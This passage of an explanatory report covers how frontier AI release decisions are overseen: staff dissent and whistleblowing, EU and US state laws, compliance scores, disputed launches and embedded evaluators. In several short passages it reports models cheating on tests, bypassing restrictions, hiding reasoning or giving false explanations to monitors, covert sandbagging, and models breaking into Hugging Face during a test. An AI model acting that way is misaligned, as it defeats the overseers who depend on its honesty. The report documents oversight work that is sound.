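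OpenAI now has some of the measures that the letter's signatories requested. It has an anonymous line and permits reports to regulators, but staff cannot take their case directly to the board committee, and the policy does not provide for an independent organisation to judge safety concerns. OpenAI says the anonymous line dates from April 2024, before the letter and the Vox report, so neither can have prompted it. Public pressure may have contributed to the company's decision to publish its reporting policy for the first time in October 2024. The letter's own effect is hard to judge because the exit agreements had already embarrassed the company and SB 53 later required some of the same measures.

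### Surveys of staff and experts

The opinions of thirteen people are weak evidence of what thousands of their colleagues think. AIWI has interviewed current and former AI company staff and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working life harder. One respondent to an anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI's account does not include the number of interviews or any percentages, so it shows that such doubts exist but does not establish how common they are.

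AIWI has also designed a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta, and asks what concerns they have, how companies evaluate concerns and what keeps people from speaking up. Every question is optional, including the one about the employer. AIWI plans to check that respondents are genuine by asking about details only an insider would know. It has promised a report but does not seem to have published results yet.

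Even a large number of genuine answers could mislead, because employees choose whether to take part. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees distrust its channel. If half of those 100 answer the survey, but only 5 percent of the other 900 do, AIWI receives 50 answers from people who distrust the channel and 45 from people who don't. In that case, 53 percent of respondents distrust the channel, compared with 10 percent of all staff. The survey could also understate distrust if the most frightened employees avoided it.

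AI companies could survey their entire staff much more easily than an outside group can, and at least one has tried to keep AIWI from reaching its employees. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI describes receiving a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company it does not name, after asking the company's staff about their support for internal channels.

Researchers have had more success surveying experts on what companies should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett of GovAI and colleagues asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about good practice, and 51 responded. The statements concerned companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. On average, respondents agreed with all 50. Ninety-eight percent agreed at least somewhat that these companies should assess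 risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that support for release gates was already broad among the experts who answered before most developers had published a framework. But the researchers chose which experts to ask, and 41 of those did not answer. It is also easier to agree that a company should assess risks than to agree that a bad assessment should stop a particular launch.

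Wording also affects survey answers. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, and 738 responded, about 17 percent of those contacted. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, but the typical answer was 10 percent when the question mentioned people losing control of advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The higher number probably comes from the wording, or from differences between the people who answered each question.

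### The letter that executives signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and Infobae gives a later total of 1,386.

Far more people signed this letter than the 2024 one, and their names and the text are public. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed, so the letter is hardly a protest against management. An employee needs less courage to sign when the boss has signed, and may even feel some pressure to.

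Infobae also stresses that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. It cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the signatories wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The letter could be signed both by someone who thought the next model should never be trained and by someone comfortable with every release planned for the year. The 1,386 signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders think a slowdown may be necessary one day, but not that they object to any particular launch.

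### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers admit their fear in private but use milder words in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

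PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It received no reply from him and no immediate comment from Anthropic or OpenAI. The posts' reach does not strengthen his claim about his colleagues, because a post can spread when people agree with it, fear what it says or promote it, regardless of how many researchers share the author's view.

The Daily Wire published an opinion piece questioning Coxon's standing. It estimated that he had been at Anthropic for five months at most, and found it odd that an entry-level employee had become a whistleblower so quickly. Five months may well be too short to learn how Anthropic makes its most important decisions. But by the same account he had previously spent about three years at OpenAI, long enough to hear what researchers say to each other. His short stay at Anthropic is weak evidence about whether he reported those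 conversations accurately.

Hubinger's agreement is more useful because he is senior, stayed at the company and used his own name, which makes the fear harder to dismiss as one junior employee's opinion. But in their general warnings, neither man identified a model that Anthropic should have held back, and a release committee would need that before it could act on them.

### Axios's report on unreleased models

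An Axios report published on November 24, 2026 dealt more directly with an actual release decision. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported that many employees doubted whether the companies could safely release their newest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries: that reinforcement learning can teach an advanced model to cheat on tests and bypass restrictions, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning, with the most advanced ones sometimes giving false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

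Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's reply is a good argument against the third proposal, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. But neither spokesperson addressed how many employees have these doubts or what would happen if most of them opposed a launch.

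Much of the technical content does not depend on the anonymous sources. OpenAI has published evidence that its models are becoming harder to monitor, and both companies have described models that cheated during training. The claim that "many" employees agree is much less certain. Two dozen people could be most of a small safety team or a tiny fraction of two companies with thousands of employees. Since contented employees have less reason to talk to reporters, interviewing twice as many people in the same way would not show what share of all staff agree.

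What each source doubted also matters. An employee might think a model is unsafe for the public but fine for vetted customers, or unsafe now but fine after more testing. To find out, a company could privately ask all its technical staff, before the launch meeting, whether they would release a specific version under the planned safeguards. It could then report the results, the number of people who did not answer, and the main objections to whoever decides on the launch.

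Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees. Sworn testimony, such as the Rogers Commission took after the Challenger accident, would at least let members of Congress ask staff and executives the same questions and compare their answers with internal documents.

### Whether an objection changed a decision

An employee's objection may be public and correct and still have no effect. AIWI reviewed six cases with named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. However, cases with no visible result are less likely to become known. The changes could also be quite different from what the whistleblower wanted. In one case, the company updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. In another, Timnit Gebru had raised concerns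 about AI ethics research at Google. By AIWI's account, Google's executives blocked the publication of her work and pushed her out, and the case later contributed to the creation of a responsible AI unit.

The order of events doesn't show whether an objection changed a decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Their objections probably mattered, but the chief executive might have reached the same conclusion from the test scores. To tell, an investigator would need a dated record of what the decision-maker planned before the objection, what the objector wrote and what the decision-maker did next. Anonymous reports make this record harder to complete because nobody can ask the objector whether the response addressed the concern. Anonymity also keeps colleagues from seeing someone refuse, and that example might influence them. In Milgram's experiments, most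 participants stopped after watching two peers refuse.

AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, the outcomes for each kind of report, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of the people who make reports later leave the company. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published some statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI found no major AI company that published statistics on how well its whistleblowing system works. The number of reports would be ambiguous without the other figures, because a company that receives none may have no serious disagreements or may have staff who don't trust the channel.

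## Legal duties, audits and studies of whether companies kept their rules

AI companies can decide whether to publish figures about their dissent channels, but they have less choice about reporting on their models. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on how developers must handle the most serious risks and what they must disclose.

### What European law requires before a release

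The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for model developers on those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how a company should decide whether to release such a model. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that fills much of this gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

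Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company sets measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then assesses the model against these levels, with a safety margin. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

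The margin has to allow for tests that underestimate the model, for later improvements, and for safeguards that stop working. OpenAI has admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra, so it should need a large margin. But the code sets no number, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its criteria, but a company with a high tolerance for risk can also meet that requirement.

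The code is stricter about separating roles, which it does much as older industries do, with executives who are responsible for the risks, a board committee or similar body for oversight, and an audit function. Another executive, who must not run research or products, monitors the process but cannot veto decisions, so a chief executive could overrule that person and still follow the code.

The company must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that explanation invalid, and how the company reached its decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. The code's later measures, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require the report by the day of release. A company acting in good faith may send a short version first and the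 full report up to 15 business days later. The short version must include the reasons for going ahead but can leave out the test results, so the regulator may not see the results until three weeks after release.

The code's rules on changes are better than those in most company frameworks. If a company plans to change a released model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, it must finish a new assessment before the change goes live. Near misses are also a reason to update the report. But the code covers only systemic risks, so an update that made a chatbot more flattering would probably not be covered.

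Under the code, a company may skip some steps, including outside tests, for a model that is no more capable or dangerous than an earlier reference model. The reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. This prevents a company from building a long chain of exempt models, in which standards could slip a little with each release.

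The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. Companies do not have to wait for permission before launching a model.

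The Commission needs skilled staff to use these powers well. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and worried that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties include publishing a safety framework and posting a report on each new frontier model before making it available to others, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, explains that the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

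SB 53's requirement that companies follow their own frameworks may affect release decisions more than any other part of the law, because it makes companies' promises enforceable. But it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. For example, OpenAI's chief executive could hardly break a rule that lets him accept any residual risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act went much further when the governor first signed it, barring developers from deploying a frontier model until they had safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called this "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The amended act instead requires developers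 to publish a report with details such as the model's release date and intended uses.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large developer as one with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. It exempts companies that only build products on other developers' models. Large developers must also give the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These summaries could be more useful than the launch reports, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer had used.

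The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new state office will be able to make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). How much the act requires may depend on what that office decides an adequate report must contain.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators took part. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028. The law sets rules on the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier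 AI Safety Law* (2026).

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complied with the law's requirements for its framework. The auditor can discover that staff skipped a required test, but may have little to say about a launch that followed every rule in a weak framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so someone who thinks a release was reckless cannot sue under it.

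| | What a release requires | Official power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A finding that the risks are acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | No prior approval; the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California, SB 53 | A published report, and compliance with the company's own framework | No prior approval; penalties afterwards |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A published report | No prior approval; penalties afterwards |
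| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A published report | No prior approval; penalties afterwards |

The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements. Developers choose whether to submit a model to its review, and the White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a set of pledges, so a company that ignored it would embarrass itself but would not break a law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one of the pledges, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies to their own devices.

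### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers began checking whether companies kept their voluntary promises long before most of these laws took effect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from them, using a detailed scoring guide and public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent.

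The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, so some companies with low scores may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The study's main recommendation is therefore that companies that make a public commitment should publish how they are meeting it, in a form that others can verify.

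The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range. Different experts might well have given different grades, though the gap between the top three and the rest was wide.

For one indicator especially relevant to release decisions, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies' frameworks with the EU code's rules on go or no-go decisions and on who is responsible for risk. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison does not show whether companies followed their published rules when a launch was at stake.

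A company can rank above another on disclosure but below it on the quality of its release decisions. Suppose one company publishes nine of ten expected documents and then launches a model that its own reviewers thought unsafe. Another publishes only six but holds a similar model back. Counting documents would give the first company 90 percent and the second 60. Disclosure is worth measuring, and these scores measure it correctly, but they don't measure the quality of the companies' decisions.

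Some outside reviewers examine the arguments in developers' risk reports. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This kind of feedback is more useful than a grade because the company can fix a weak argument before relying on it again. But the main model covered by the report had already been on sale for about five months. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports since then, and in mid-October 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was still reviewing a chapter of the company's August report.

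### Disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card), although it had promised the US government and others to report publicly on its powerful models. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, which Google denied. Calling the release experimental did not make the model any safer for the people already using it. The missing card was easy to notice, but it is much harder to tell whether the tests behind it were good enough.

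In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model and so did not need one. This was a reasonable reading of its rule, because OpenAI already had more capable models. But as with minor updates, the company decided for itself whether the rule applied.

A more serious dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for hacking, and its Preparedness Framework requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without this protection and therefore violated SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks.

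OpenAI denied the allegation, saying that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, according to indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The plain wording of the framework favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause damage unsupervised. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and supplied the evidence that the model fell outside it. The attorney general could challenge that interpretation under SB 53, but a private watchdog cannot inspect the evidence. The case is valuable because the dispute was about a missing safeguard rather than a missing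 document. Outsiders could argue about the safeguard only because OpenAI had published both the rule and its interpretation.

### How long outside testers had

According to the EU code, at least 20 business days is enough time for most model tests. Evaluators also need suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards and its chain of thought where appropriate. Unless an exemption applies, the company must also have independent outsiders test the model. If it can't find qualified ones, it may test alone but must treat the lack of outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty.

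Testers have often had less time than that. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to test its models, although one person who tested GPT-4 had six months. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, and called its results preliminary. It had about four weeks with GPT-5 later that year, just enough to match the code's example. These cases cover only one developer and a few testers, so they don't show the industry average. Automation may let testers do more in a week than they could in 2023.

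More testing time would not fix every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A model can do harm months earlier, while it is still inside the company, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, and testing the final version could not have prevented that. Many risks also depend on how the company works, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which a tester who sees only the model can't check.

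### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could watch a model develop during training and talk to staff. Unlike outside scorers, they could also follow the company's decisions on how it builds and deploys the model, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.

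Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That would pay for far more staff than small nonprofits can afford, and CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who would pay for evaluators' work. But AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the same day with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition, because it also helps its own clients adopt Claude.

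Companies and evaluators then argued about who would control what evaluators published. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Both companies have secrets worth protecting, but the information most useful to a competitor may also be what readers need to judge the risk.

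By October 15, Anthropic had given METR much of what Amodei promised. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Newer evaluators get less than METR. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

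OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, evaluators cannot access the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible because OpenAI committed to much less under the accord than Altman promised.

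| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Approval needed to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
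| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining the company and that the models have not attempted this during internal use. Even such a narrow assignment can produce useful evidence, because readers can learn more from a refuted claim than from a general statement that the evaluator found the company cooperative.

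Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it may also keep the public from learning what engineers know and have not written down.

Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

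### What an auditor would need to see

To judge a release decision, and not just the paperwork, an auditor has to find out what whoever made it knew that day. The auditor would need every test result available at the time, including those from failed and unfinished tests, the passing scores that staff had set beforehand, and the recommendation with its earlier drafts. The dispute over Google's Bard was about whether a manager had removed the reviewers' advice not to launch, which an auditor could not have determined from the final document alone.

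Private interviews matter for the same reason. METR asked for them in its October proposal to developers, along with prompt publication and openness about any limits on access. An auditor could ask the people who ran the tests what they would have decided, then check whether the chief executive heard their view. The auditor should also choose which decisions to examine, because the company could otherwise present its most careful launch as typical. Those decisions should include models the company held back and changes that never went through a release review.

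A single release decision is hard to judge by its result, because a careless launch can turn out well. An auditor could learn more from many decisions if staff wrote down their predictions beforehand. Suppose a company estimated a 5 percent chance of a serious incident for each of 20 independent releases, or about one expected incident in total. If five releases led to incidents, the auditor would have good reason to think the estimates were too low, because five or more would do so only about 0.3 percent of the time if the estimates were accurate. Developers don't appear to publish predictions in this form.

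Transluce may be the first of OpenAI's four evaluators to see part of this evidence. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how OpenAI uses alignment test results when deciding whether to release a model.
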